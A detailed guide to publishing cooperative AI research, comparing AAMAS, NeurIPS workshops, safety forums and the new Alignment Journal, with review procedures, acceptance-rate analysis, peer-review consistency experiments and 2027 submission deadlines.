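# Publishing cooperative AI research at AAMAS and at NeurIPS workshops

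## AAMAS, the Cooperative AI workshops and the safety forums

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help agents, human or machine, reach jointly better outcomes, and on the risks when they fail to. Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) set out the term in *Cooperative AI*, the announcement of a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their examples of cooperation problems ranged from highway driving to disarmament. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues for a narrow scope, to keep the term distinct from related terms such as aligned AI or trustworthy AI. Researchers mostly publish this work at the academic conference AAMAS, at workshops attached to machine-learning conferences, or on web forums where AI safety researchers post their work.

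Suppose two AI agents are negotiating the sale of a used machine. The seller's firm would accept anything above $60,000 and the buyer's firm would pay up to $100,000, so a sale at any price in between would benefit both firms, by a combined $40,000. To get the larger share, the seller's agent commits to refusing anything under $90,000. For the same reason, the buyer's agent commits to refusing anything over $70,000, and neither learns of the other's commitment until it is too late. No price now satisfies both, so the sale falls through and the firms lose the $40,000 gain, although neither agent misjudged the machine's value and either commitment would have worked against an opponent that had made none.

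Researchers on multi-agent systems (several autonomous programs acting in one environment) were working on bargaining of this kind well before 2020. Jeffrey Rosenschein, a panellist at that year's workshop, directs a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The group became known for its early work on negotiation among agents, according to the workshop page of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research in the field and brings researchers together. The group used game theory and mechanism design, which is the study of how to set rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants still reach a good result.

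Safety researchers are interested in the same example for a different reason. The sale failed even though both agents did what their owners wanted, so making each system more obedient to its user would not have saved it. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list commitment problems among the factors that can underlie the risks from many interacting AI systems, and argue that such systems pose distinct challenges for safety and governance. CAIF also points out that cooperative skills can be used to do harm. An agent good at understanding others is better placed to deceive them, and an agent able to bind itself to a fair agreement can also bind itself to a threat. The foundation therefore wants to support "differential progress", meaning faster progress on skills that raise everyone's welfare than on skills that work equally well for coercion.

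### Conference, workshop and forum

AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, is the main academic conference on the subject. The non-profit foundation IFAAMAS runs it. According to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), three earlier meetings merged to form it: the International Conference on Autonomous Agents, the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems, and the International Workshop on Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages. The merged conference first met in Bologna in 2002 and reached its 25th edition in Paphos, Cyprus, in May 2026. A program committee reviews submissions, and accepted papers go into permanent proceedings.

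AAMAS is an archival venue because it publishes papers in permanent proceedings. Journals are archival too. Once a paper appears in an archival venue, its authors cannot submit it to another, so the choice is hard to undo. After a non-archival appearance, authors can still submit the paper to a conference or journal.

NeurIPS treats all its workshops as non-archival. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) states that workshop papers do not appear in the proceedings and that each workshop's organisers decide whether to put accepted papers online. It describes a workshop as an informal, one-day meeting for discussing work in progress. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of the 454 valid proposals that researchers submitted for this year's workshops, which take place in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta between 11 and 13 December. Workshop papers may later be submitted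 to a conference, but the guidance tells organisers to turn away work that a machine-learning conference has already published.

Authors should still check the rules of any venue where they may later submit the work, because other venues need not accept a workshop's "non-archival" label. According to *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), the site of an ICML workshop, the computer-vision conference CVPR counts a peer-reviewed workshop paper of more than four pages as published, even if the workshop calls itself non-archival. That would include an eight-page workshop paper. Some workshops also publish proceedings. COINE, a workshop on norms and institutions among agents that met at AAMAS 2026, belongs to a series that has produced 17 volumes of post-proceedings with Springer, according to AAMAS's *Workshops* (2026).

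Among the safety forums, LessWrong is a general discussion site. Its team also maintains the Alignment Forum, which is for research on aligning powerful AI with human values. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the site officially launched on 29 October 2018, after a beta version in July, and replaced an older Agent Foundations Forum from about 2015.

Its founders deliberately chose a forum over a journal or conference. They restated their reason in 2021 in the site's questions and answers (which include *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*). They wrote that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers to discuss and collaborate, but that a well-designed forum is now more promising because it publishes immediately, lets many readers rate a contribution, and makes work easy to share by link. They called this distributed rating "peer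 review", in quotation marks. They also saw alignment as a field without settled methods, and thought that helping its researchers communicate was among the best things anyone could do for it.

The Alignment Forum restricts who can post directly. In 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts. Everyone else could post on LessWrong, where a member might promote their work, or, from August of that year, submit to the Alignment Forum directly and perhaps wait a few days for a decision. In just under three years, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. The founders hoped the site would become the "archive and library of the field", but a post there does not count as an archival academic publication because it does not appear in a journal or proceedings. Some interest in a journal has returned.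 The announcement *An Alignment Journal* proposes to start with foundational research because people often report that conferences serve it poorly.

### The workshops of 2020 and 2021

The first Cooperative AI workshop, an attempt to give the subject its own meeting within machine learning, took place online on 12 December 2020 as part of NeurIPS. Its nine organisers were Dario Amodei, Yoram Bachrach, Vincent Conitzer, Allan Dafoe, Thore Graepel, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Sarit Kraus and Kate Larson. The sponsors included the Knowledge 4 All Foundation and the Partnership on AI. DeepMind appears to have been another, because a company description on the workshop's page matches DeepMind's on the following year's page.

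The programme was broad for a machine-learning event. James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on international conflict, and Hadfield, a professor of law, both gave keynotes. Kraus and Peter Stone, who work on multi-agent systems, also spoke. The accepted papers were similarly mixed. Some were clearly about safety, such as a set of diagnostic environments for testing algorithms that learn rewards or imitate people, and a study of how a demonstrator's irrationality affects what a machine infers about that person's goals. Others could have gone to AAMAS, including a paper by Stone and two co-authors on ad hoc teamwork, in which agents must collaborate without prior coordination.

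The second workshop, also held online at NeurIPS, took place on 14 December 2021 with five new organisers: Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) page, they divided the subject in two. The first half was incentives, or how to build systems that do well when interests partly conflict and that encourage others to cooperate. The organisers' example was bargaining, which is what the haggling agents above are doing. The second half was how agents that already want to cooperate can do so in practice, for instance with a partner they have never met in training. Two drivers who both want to avoid a collision, but have no convention about who goes first, face this second kind of problem.

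Bargaining was also a topic among the papers accepted in 2021. One paper was about choosing bargaining strategies automatically, and another was about bargaining over coalitions in vehicle routing. Julian Stastny, Jesse Clifton, Dafoe and others contributed "Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI".

Both workshops used double-blind review and accepted papers of up to eight pages in the NeurIPS format, excluding references, acknowledgements and supplementary material. The organisers promised to make accepted papers public as non-archival reports, which authors could later submit to archival conferences or journals. Authors waited about a month for a decision, from 2 to 30 October in 2020 and from 25 September to 26 October in 2021.

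The second workshop added a mentoring scheme that paired junior researchers who planned to submit a paper with senior researchers who had relevant expertise. Mentors commented on the method and the draft by email and in a video or telephone call. Anyone who had completed less than three years of a PhD could apply, and if mentors ran short, the organisers would give priority to applicants from underrepresented groups. Venues rarely offer help before submission, and it would have mattered most to people without a supervisor in the field. The organisers also set aside sponsors' money to help participants from underrepresented groups with registration fees, as the 2020 organisers had.

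### What CAIF did and did not do

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could not have run the first Cooperative AI workshop, although people often think of the workshops as CAIF's and its website hosts their pages. CAIF became public only on 4 May 2021, five months after that workshop, through *Cooperative AI*, a commentary in Nature by Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021). All six co-authors had helped to organise the 2020 workshop. An early CAIF page still called the foundation a "forthcoming charitable entity", with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. (CAIF's site now credits the $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures.) The workshop's organisers went on to build the foundation, and four of the five prospective trustees named on that early page (Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield and Amodei) came from the organising team.

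In 2021 CAIF was one of the sponsors, along with Google DeepMind, but the named organisers were individual researchers at companies and universities. They still had close ties to CAIF. Hughes, Jaques, Foerster and Brown are all listed as advisors on its current site, although the list is undated, so they may not yet have been advisors when they ran the workshop. It is therefore accurate for a CV to list a paper "at the NeurIPS Cooperative AI workshop", while "CAIF's workshop" slightly overstates the foundation's role in 2021 and is wrong for 2020.

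In an early statement of its plans, which is still on its site, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) recalled the 2020 workshop and said it intended "to continue to organize workshops" at major conferences, naming IJCAI and AAAI (two general AI conferences), AAMAS and NeurIPS. But the workshops section of its *Events* page lists only those of 2020 and 2021, and credits them to "the Cooperative AI community". At NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, CAIF instead ran contests in which participants built agents to cooperate in simulated environments.

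The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) does not appear to have held a later workshop at NeurIPS or AAMAS. It announced none in its *Blog* posts up to September 2026, and in early December 2026 its home page advertised seminars and fellowships. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, highlighted a summer school, a retreat, grants and the NeurIPS contest from 2024, but no conference workshop. None of the 102 workshops at NeurIPS 2026 or the 17 at AAMAS 2026 has "Cooperative AI" in its title. The evidence for 2022 to 2025 is thinner because it comes only from CAIF's own pages, and a workshop with another title and CAIF staff among its organisers could have been missed. However, CAIF would probably have included such a workshop in its own list of events.

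CAIF has also taken part in conferences in smaller ways. In 2023 its research director, Lewis Hammond, gave a keynote (Hammond, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2023) at a NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security organised by Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Security*). In 2026 the foundation co-hosted an evening social at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. It also convened a policy workshop with the Brookings Institution at the Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which led to CAIF's *New Memo* (2026).

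The recent workshop most like the old ones is Trustworthy AI for Good, which met at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Cooperative AI was one of its two special themes, covering negotiation, commitment and conflict resolution, and CAIF paid for a best-paper prize and travel support for that theme. The workshop took papers of two to eight pages, reviewed them double-blind and was non-archival. It meets again at NeurIPS in Paris this month. At AAMAS, a paper on bargaining or institutions would suit COINE or the Games, Agents, and Incentives Workshop, both of which met in Paphos in May.

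## Choosing where to send a paper: credibility and quality of review

A finished cooperative AI paper can go to AAMAS, a non-archival workshop, a general machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS, a safety forum, or the new Alignment Journal. AAMAS is usually the best choice for technical work on bargaining, commitment or coordination, because its reviewers know the subject and publication there counts in an academic career. It is a weaker choice for conceptual arguments about advanced AI, which few conference reviewers know well. At any venue, a single acceptance or rejection is an unreliable sign of a paper's quality. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

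### How AAMAS reviews a paper

The AAMAS program committee consists of ordinary members, senior members and area chairs. For the 2026 conference, IFAAMAS counted over 800 ordinary members, 113 senior members and 46 area chairs, plus many auxiliary reviewers. Nobody serves as a senior member or area chair for more than two years in a row. The committee reviewed 1,359 main-track papers, almost all of which received at least three reviews and a meta-review summarising them. That averages about twelve papers per senior member and five reviews per ordinary member, or fewer if auxiliary reviewers wrote many of them.

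AAMAS's *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2027 require reviewers to have a PhD in computer science or a closely related field. PhD students qualify from their third year if they have at least three peer-reviewed publications at relevant venues. This rule excludes beginners but, read literally, also political scientists and legal scholars, such as the two who gave keynotes at the 2020 Cooperative AI workshop. Computer scientists will therefore probably review even a paper that borrows heavily from the study of war or contract law.

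Reviews for 2027 were due on 13 November. Authors could answer them from 20 to 24 November, and reviewers then had until 3 December to discuss the rebuttal and update their reviews. A review counts as unfinished until the reviewer confirms having read the rebuttal. Decisions follow on 21 December.

Reviewing is double-blind, so authors must keep their names out of the paper and its supplementary material. A reviewer may still guess who wrote a paper from its citations or from earlier work, and AAMAS does not treat that as a violation. The guidelines encourage reviewers to look at supplementary material but do not require it, so a proof that appears only in an appendix may go unchecked.

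AAMAS also forbids reviewers from putting any part of a submission into an AI system, and from using AI to write the substance of a review or choose a score. They may use AI to polish their own prose if they disclose nothing confidential. If a review looks AI-generated or seems to have little to do with the paper, the reviewer may have to revise it. Other venues are moving towards AI-assisted review. AAAI tried an AI reviewer for its 2026 conference, according to the Alignment Journal's survey of such experiments. Under the journal's own plan, described in *An Alignment Journal*, reviewers could use language models freely and might also receive a report from a specialised AI review service, at a cost of $30 to $50 a paper.

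### The alternatives

NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, uses much the same procedure on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021, and that 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw them. In 2026, papers were due on 6 May and decisions came twenty weeks later, on 24 September, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker.

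A conference of that size can easily assign a paper to the wrong reviewer. The organisers of the Reinforcement Learning Conference described the problem this October, when they moved to accepting papers all year round. They wrote that a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, so it ends up matching them by availability and not necessarily by expertise (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026). A single decision date also means that some papers are decided when a review is missing or the discussion needed more time. AAMAS has a single date too, but a mismatch should do less harm there, since nearly everyone in the pool works on agents. Some general conferences have tried to recruit specialists instead. AAAI-26, for example, had a special track on AI alignment, and Language Log's *Alignment* reproduced the call for papers.

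The wait is shorter at a workshop, about a month for the Cooperative AI workshops. *An Alignment Journal* argues that workshops filter poorly, are expensive to attend and give researchers no formal publication to show an employer. It describes the forums as extremely fast but uneven, with deep expert review rare except for the most popular posts. It promotes a rival venue, but neither criticism is very controversial.

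That rival, the Alignment Journal, opened to all authors on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Its topics include game theory, mechanism design and multi-agent systems. An editor looks for reviewers suited to each paper, and researchers can nominate themselves as reviewers. One of the journal's seven advisers, Vincent Conitzer, helped to organise the first Cooperative AI workshop.

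The journal pays its reviewers, which is unusual. Under a sample pay scale in the April plan, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week before the four-week deadline, would earn $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organisers had tried a simpler version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, which cost about $850 a paper. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference, so paying for a report evidently does not guarantee further discussion. The conference deadline may also explain why the first reports were prompt.

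It is too early to say whether the Alignment Journal will be fast. Its home page lists four papers under review. All four still need reviewers, and two have none.

| Venue | Who reviews | What the author gets | Wait | Who gives it weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAMAS | Computer scientists, mostly in multi-agent systems | Usually three reviews, a rebuttal and a meta-review | One round a year, decisions in December | Multi-agent researchers, academic employers |
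| NeurIPS | A very large pool from all of machine learning | Usually three reviews, a rebuttal and a meta-review | One round a year, 20 weeks in 2026 | Employers across AI |
| Workshop | Reviewers recruited by the organisers | Light review and a chance to present | About a month | People in the same subfield |
| Safety forum | Whoever chooses to comment | Anything from silence to detailed criticism | None, or a few days | Alignment researchers |
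| Alignment Journal | Paid reviewers chosen for the paper | Reviews and, if accepted, a public review summary | Reviews nominally in four weeks | Too new to tell |

Employers who cannot read every paper often rely on ranked lists of venues, and these lists rate AAMAS differently. The CORE ranking (now ICORE) put it in the top class, A*, in 2023. The China Computer Federation, whose list matters for graduation and promotion at many Chinese universities, put it in class B in 2022, one class below NeurIPS and AAAI. CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences, has counted AAAI and IJCAI but not AAMAS. Lists change, so an author who needs a publication for a job or a degree should check the current edition of the list the institution uses.

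### The dispute over peer review

Some academics who work on AI safety have long urged their colleagues on the forums to submit more work to conferences. They argue that forum posts mostly reach people who already talk to one another, and miss outsiders who could improve or refute the work. The usual reply is that specialists need not write for outsiders. Climate modellers, for example, write mainly for each other in their own jargon, and their important results still get out because some of their colleagues enjoy explaining them. People who take this view also argue that, for some projects, getting a paper into a machine-learning conference would halve the amount of research done.

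That is a reasonable defence for a researcher whose few real peers all read the Alignment Forum. It works less well for cooperative AI, because many specialists in negotiation and mechanism design are at AAMAS. An author who writes for AAMAS is still writing for specialists, and they are the people most likely to notice if someone has already proved the same result.

A second argument is that forum posts are less trustworthy than formally reviewed work. Commenters may not be experts, and they cannot stop a post from appearing, so its author is free to ignore them. The post can stay up unchanged even if a dispute in the comments is never resolved. Upvotes come largely from readers who share the author's assumptions, some of which outsiders have never accepted. Critics conclude that funders and policymakers should give much more weight to claims that have passed formal review.

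Defenders of the forums answer that anyone can read the comments, while referees argue with authors in private, and that careful authors circulate drafts among knowledgeable colleagues before posting. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier proposal, agrees that the deepest reviews of alignment work take place in such private documents. But readers cannot see those reviews, and a newcomer without contacts cannot get one. Private review may therefore produce sound work without giving outsiders the means to recognize it, which credibility requires.

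Academic review also draws serious complaints that decisions are slow, many reviews show little effort, and reviewers who do not know alignment get stuck on side issues. Supporters of peer review reply that careful checking takes somebody's time under any system, so the delay does not prove waste. An author can also avoid most of the delay by posting a preprint. The complaint about expertise is harder to answer, and how much it matters depends on the paper. A game theorist can check a bargaining theorem without any view on superintelligence, but may have little useful to say about whether future AI systems would make threats at all.

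Some papers seem to fit no conference. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* gives two examples: "Risks from Learned Optimization", on how a trained system might acquire goals of its own, and "Logical Induction", on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Opinions differed on how common such papers were. One commenter on the proposal estimated that top AI journals would turn down about two great papers a year, and wanted to see more than twenty before anyone started a new journal. The same commenter warned that publication in an obscure journal certifies nothing, and another feared that the journal would isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI. The proposer replied that computer scientists build careers on conference papers, so a journal that also took extended versions of those papers would not harm anyone's career. The Alignment Journal has adopted a similar policy,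 but it has yet to establish its prestige.

### What happened when two committees reviewed the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the program chairs sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

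To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers of a paper perceive, how harsh or lenient the individual reviewer generally is, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they corrected for harshness, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from shared quality (1.28) and half from personal opinion (1.27).

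They then compared the scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation (0.05), which may be partly because accepted papers all scored fairly high. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

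The 2021 experiment was about five times as large. Beygelzimer and colleagues duplicated a random 10% of submissions, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each and split them at random between the two copies. The committees did not know about the experiment. They disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 882 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which count as agreement. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

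One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions would have given about 77%, so the reviewers did add information. A second committee had a 49.4% chance of accepting a paper that the first had accepted, and a 14.9% chance of accepting one that the first had rejected. The selection of papers for talks or spotlights was close to random. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers, and agreed on three. More worryingly, one committee accepted four papers in which the review process eventually found a fatal flaw, including one as a spotlight.

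Careless reviewing cannot explain all of this, because even people who know the work well value different things in it. In a survey from the same year, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

An author should therefore read a rejection as weak evidence about the paper's quality, fix what the reviewers got right and submit again. Someone judging a CV can treat one acceptance as a sign that the paper passed a review that screens out some weak papers but not all, and should put more trust in several acceptances. Both experiments covered only NeurIPS. AAMAS has a similar acceptance rate for full papers and usually the same number of reviews, so its decisions are probably about as noisy, although a narrower pool of reviewers might agree more often. The figures don't apply to forum comments, because a forum makes no accept-or-reject decision. Both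 experiments were also run before reviewers could easily have a chatbot write a review, which could since have made decisions more uniform or more arbitrary.

### Three example papers

Suppose the first paper proves that two haggling agents can always avoid a failed sale if each makes its commitment depend on the other's. It should go to AAMAS, where the game theory reviewers can judge both the proof and its novelty. The central argument should be in the eight pages of the main text, not in an appendix. The Alignment Journal would also suit the paper, since it is for results that matter whichever model is current, and it lists theorems first among them. But both venues are archival, and the journal will consider an expanded conference paper only if the expansion is substantial. Adding proofs that were left out for space is not enough, so an author who wants both publications needs a second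 result.

The second paper reports that, in several hundred negotiations, language-model agents made more threats when they believed the other side was also an AI. A workshop is a good first venue, because the models will soon be out of date and early criticism of the set-up would be useful. The full version can then go to AAMAS, which now has an area for generative and agentic AI, or to a machine-learning conference if the author wants a wider readership. The Alignment Journal would probably decline it without review, as it does with tests of models' capabilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. It might reconsider if the author could explain why the threats occur in a way that would also apply to the next generation of models.

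The third paper is a conceptual argument that advanced AI systems serving rival states could end up in a conflict that neither state wants. No standard conference track fits it well. A forum post is the best first step, because the most likely objections will come from people who have thought about the same scenario, and they may reply within days. A post is not archival, so it should not prevent a later submission to AAMAS.

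If the argument holds up, the Alignment Journal is the natural place to send the paper next, provided the author can make the argument "precise enough to be wrong", as the journal asks of conceptual work. The journal rejects position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution and is currently unlikely to review papers on governance, so the paper should focus on how the conflict arises and leave out treaties. The author must also post a preprint under their own name first. A shorter version could instead go to the Blue Sky Ideas track at AAMAS, which accepted 17 of 129 submissions in 2026.

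## Submitting to AAMAS: areas, routes and dates

It is too late to submit any of these papers to the main track of AAMAS 2027, which closed on 8 October 2026, or to Blue Sky Ideas, which closed on 12 November. An author with a new paper can still try a workshop or a smaller track, and otherwise has to wait for AAMAS 2028. In both 2025 and 2026, the main track's deadlines were 1 October for abstracts and 8 October for papers, so the deadlines for AAMAS 2028 will probably be around the same time of year.

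### Choosing an area of interest

Authors assign their paper to one of eleven areas of interest when they submit it. Under the 2026 rules, the area's chairs check that the abstract is within scope. If it is not, they look for a better area and reject the paper without review if they find none. Four of the areas suit cooperative AI.

The Generative and Agentic AI area, new in 2026, covers work on agents built from language models and other generative models. AAMAS's 2026 *Main Track* call lists value alignment, the safety of agentic systems, and the cooperation and coordination of generative agents among its topics. The experiment on whether language-model agents threaten other AIs more often would go in this area. Kate Larson, who helped organise the first Cooperative AI workshop, was one of the four area chairs in 2026.

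The Game Theory and Economic Paradigms area covers bargaining, auctions, voting, fair allocation and coalition formation. It is the natural place for a theorem about bargaining agents that make conditional commitments, or for any paper whose main claim is about incentives or equilibria.

Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms, and Ethics (COINE, like the workshop) covers the rules and social arrangements that agents act under. Its topics include teamwork, reputation, accountability and regulation. Suppose a paper proposes a public register in which trading agents must record their commitments, and simulates which penalties make them comply. That paper belongs in COINE, even though its agents also bargain.

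Learning and Adaptation takes work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, such as a method for training agents to cooperate with partners they have never met.

The areas overlap. The 2026 call listed "Bargaining and Negotiation" under game theory and "Negotiation and Argumentation" under COINE, and both COINE and the generative area cover safety. One way to choose an area is by which reviewers would catch the paper's most likely mistake. Game theorists would catch a faulty step in an equilibrium proof, while people who work with language models would notice that an experiment's result might depend on the wording of a prompt. The areas are almost unchanged for 2027. According to ISPR's *Call*, a copy of the 2027 announcement posted by the International Society for Presence Research, the only new name is Innovative Applications and Societal Impact, formerly Innovative Applications.

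### What the 2026 acceptance rates show

For the 2026 conference, authors registered 1,842 abstracts. Papadopoulos (2026), in *The 25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS 2026)*, reports 1,455 full submissions. After withdrawals and desk rejections, the committee reviewed 1,359. It accepted 338 (24.9%) as full papers and another 193 as two-page extended abstracts, for an overall acceptance rate of 39.1%. IFAAMAS gives slightly higher rates, 25.5% and "around 40%", perhaps because it excluded some withdrawn papers from the total.

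The rates for the four relevant areas were as follows.

| Area | Submissions counted | Accepted in full | Accepted in either form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and Adaptation | 385 | 18% | 28% |
| Generative and Agentic AI | 191 | 18% | 31% |
| Game Theory and Economic Paradigms | 285 | 24% | 38% |
| COINE | 53 | 25% | 38% |

All four full-paper rates are below the overall rate of 25.5%, but this doesn't mean that cooperative AI papers face unusually tough areas, because the area rates and the overall rate have different denominators. The counts for all eleven areas add up to 1,541, more than the number of papers reviewed or even submitted, so they probably include some abstracts that never became papers. Multiplying each area's rate by its count gives a total of about 339 full acceptances, almost exactly the true number, so the average rate on this larger base is about 22%. Game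 theory and COINE were slightly above that average, and the other two areas were below it.

Should an author whose paper fits both COINE and the generative area choose COINE because it accepted 25% and not 18%? COINE had only 53 submissions, so chance alone could easily move its rate by several points. The standard error of a proportion *p* among *n* papers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

- COINE: √(0.25 × 0.75 / 53) = 5.95 percentage points
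- Generative and Agentic AI: √(0.18 × 0.82 / 191) = 2.78 percentage points
- The difference between them: √(5.95² + 2.78²) = 6.6 percentage points

The 7-point gap is thus about one standard error, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +20 points. If two areas had the same underlying acceptance rate, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time. COINE accepted about 13 papers, and at the generative area's rate it would have accepted nine or ten.

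Even a real gap would be a poor reason to choose an area that fits the paper less well. The papers in the two areas may have differed in quality, and a language-model experiment won't necessarily do better with reviewers who mostly study norms.

### Proceedings or Findings

Until 2026, a paper that narrowly missed full acceptance could appear as an extended abstract, and its authors could still submit the full version to a later AAMAS. The 2027 program chairs confirm in their AAMAS Q&A that extended abstracts have been discontinued. Findings, a second archival volume modelled on one that the Association for Computational Linguistics publishes, replaces them.

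Papers cannot be submitted directly to Findings. The committee first considers every main-track paper for the Proceedings, then considers the rest for Findings unless the authors opted out on the submission form. Papers in the two volumes have the same length and format. According to the AAMAS guidance on Findings, papers there should be sound and make a clear contribution, but one more limited in scope, generality, validation or expected impact. The type of paper does not determine the volume, so a strong negative result or replication can still appear in the Proceedings. Proceedings papers are presented as both a talk and a poster, and Findings papers only as a poster, according to the organisers' AAMAS announcement.

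Findings is archival, so if the haggling theorem appears there, its author cannot send the same paper to NeurIPS or the Alignment Journal afterwards. An author who opts out can still submit the paper elsewhere but risks ending up with only the reviews. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment showed that a second committee seldom accepts a paper that the first rejected. A paper good enough for Findings should have better odds than most rejected papers, especially after revision, but they may still be poor. Staying in is therefore the better choice for most authors, and certainly for a PhD student who needs a publication soon. Opting out makes sense for someone who has time and a specific plan to strengthen the paper.

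Nobody yet knows how employers will regard an AAMAS Findings paper, since the first volume comes out in 2027. The volume's size is also uncertain, but it will include about 14% of reviewed papers if it takes the same share as extended abstracts did in 2026.

Authors whose papers are now under review made this choice in October. Anyone who regrets it could ask the program chairs about withdrawing, as some authors did in 2026 after their papers were accepted.

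### Other ways in

**Blue Sky Ideas** is for visionary or provocative papers of up to four pages. It accepted 13% of submissions in 2026, so it is not an easier route than the main track. Under AAMAS's 2027 *Call for Blue Sky Ideas*, reviewers judge relevance, novelty, grounding in existing research, likely impact and rigour. Authors also submit a statement of their track record, which the track chairs consider but reviewers cannot see. The chairs promise only a light check that the authors have the expertise to argue for their proposed research direction. This check could still count against a newcomer whose previous work is all on LessWrong, so such an author should use the statement to explain what that work achieved.

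Review now has two phases. In the first, papers get light reviews, and the chairs were due to reject those with no realistic chance of acceptance by 30 November. The remaining papers get full reviews, a rebuttal period from 4 to 7 January and a decision on 21 January.

**The AAAI track** lets authors quickly resubmit papers that AAAI has just rejected. In 2026 it accepted 19 of 37 submissions (51%), but these had already been filtered, because AAMAS's *AAAI Track* call admitted only papers from AAAI's main track that every reviewer had rated "weak reject" or better. Authors had to send the original submission, all the AAAI reviews and scores, a revised version with the changes in colour, and up to two pages explaining how they had answered the reviewers. They received only a short meta-review.

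The 2027 version, now called the AAAI Fast Track, closes on 11 December. AAAI (2026) scheduled its final main-track decisions for 30 November, which leaves eleven days to revise. Authors should check the 2027 conditions before they start, particularly if their paper was in AAAI's separate track on AI alignment, which the 2026 conditions excluded.

**AAMAS's own workshops** take place just before the main conference. Several of the 2026 workshops would suit cooperative AI:

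- Adaptive and Learning Agents includes learning to cooperate among its topics. It drew more than 170 participants, according to AAMAS (2026), the organisers' report on the conference. As ALA (2025) explains, authors could submit a paper that AAMAS had rejected if they attached the reviews and a comparison of the two versions.
- The Games, Agents, and Incentives Workshop, with more than 100 participants, covers game theory and social choice.
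- COINE took full papers of 16 pages in Springer's format, and shorter papers on early ideas. Its reviewers know who the authors are. COINE's *Call for Papers* also described plans to invite revised and extended papers for a Springer volume. An author who wants to publish the work elsewhere should probably present it at the workshop and decline that invitation.
- Rebellion and Disobedience in AI asked when an agent should refuse an instruction, and Strategic Engineering asked how language models can turn everyday situations into formal games.
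- ASI, a workshop on agents for societal impact, had no archival proceedings and took position papers of up to four pages.

Workshops change from year to year. Organisers of the 2027 workshops have until 9 December to post their calls.

**The Workshop Outreach Pipeline** encourages authors to submit papers from non-archival workshops at other conferences to AAMAS. In 2026, the eligible conferences are AAAI, IJCAI, ECAI, ICML and NeurIPS. These papers go through the same review as any other main-track submission, but committee members from a participating workshop can join the AAMAS committee and ask to review papers that came from it. This should help authors whose topic few AAMAS reviewers know.

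This year's NeurIPS workshops meet two months after the AAMAS deadline, so an author who wants to use comments from one of them, such as Trustworthy AI for Good, will have to aim for AAMAS 2028. In the 2026 pilot, authors also had to name the workshop in the paper's first footnote, according to the AAMAS form for interested authors. If the workshop has posted its accepted papers online, that footnote makes the authors easy to identify.

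AAMAS also has a track where researchers can present their recent articles from the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, if the work has not already appeared as a full paper at an archival conference. Only three did so in 2026. The AAMAS chairs emailed eligible authors.

### The 2027 calendar

Main-track authors submitted on 8 October 2026 and will get a decision on 21 December. Final versions of accepted papers are due on 25 January, and the conference runs from 3 to 7 May 2027 in Hanoi, nearly seven months after submission. At least one author has to register and plan to present. In 2026 the organisers allowed remote talks only in exceptional cases, so authors should budget for the trip.

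The AAMAS calendar lists five kinds of submission that are still open after 6 December:

| Submission | Deadline | Decision | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutorial proposal | 10 December | 30 December | Teaching a subject to conference participants |
| AAAI Fast Track | 11 December | 1 February | A revised paper that AAAI rejected |
| Demonstration | 27 December | 27 January | A short paper and a working system |
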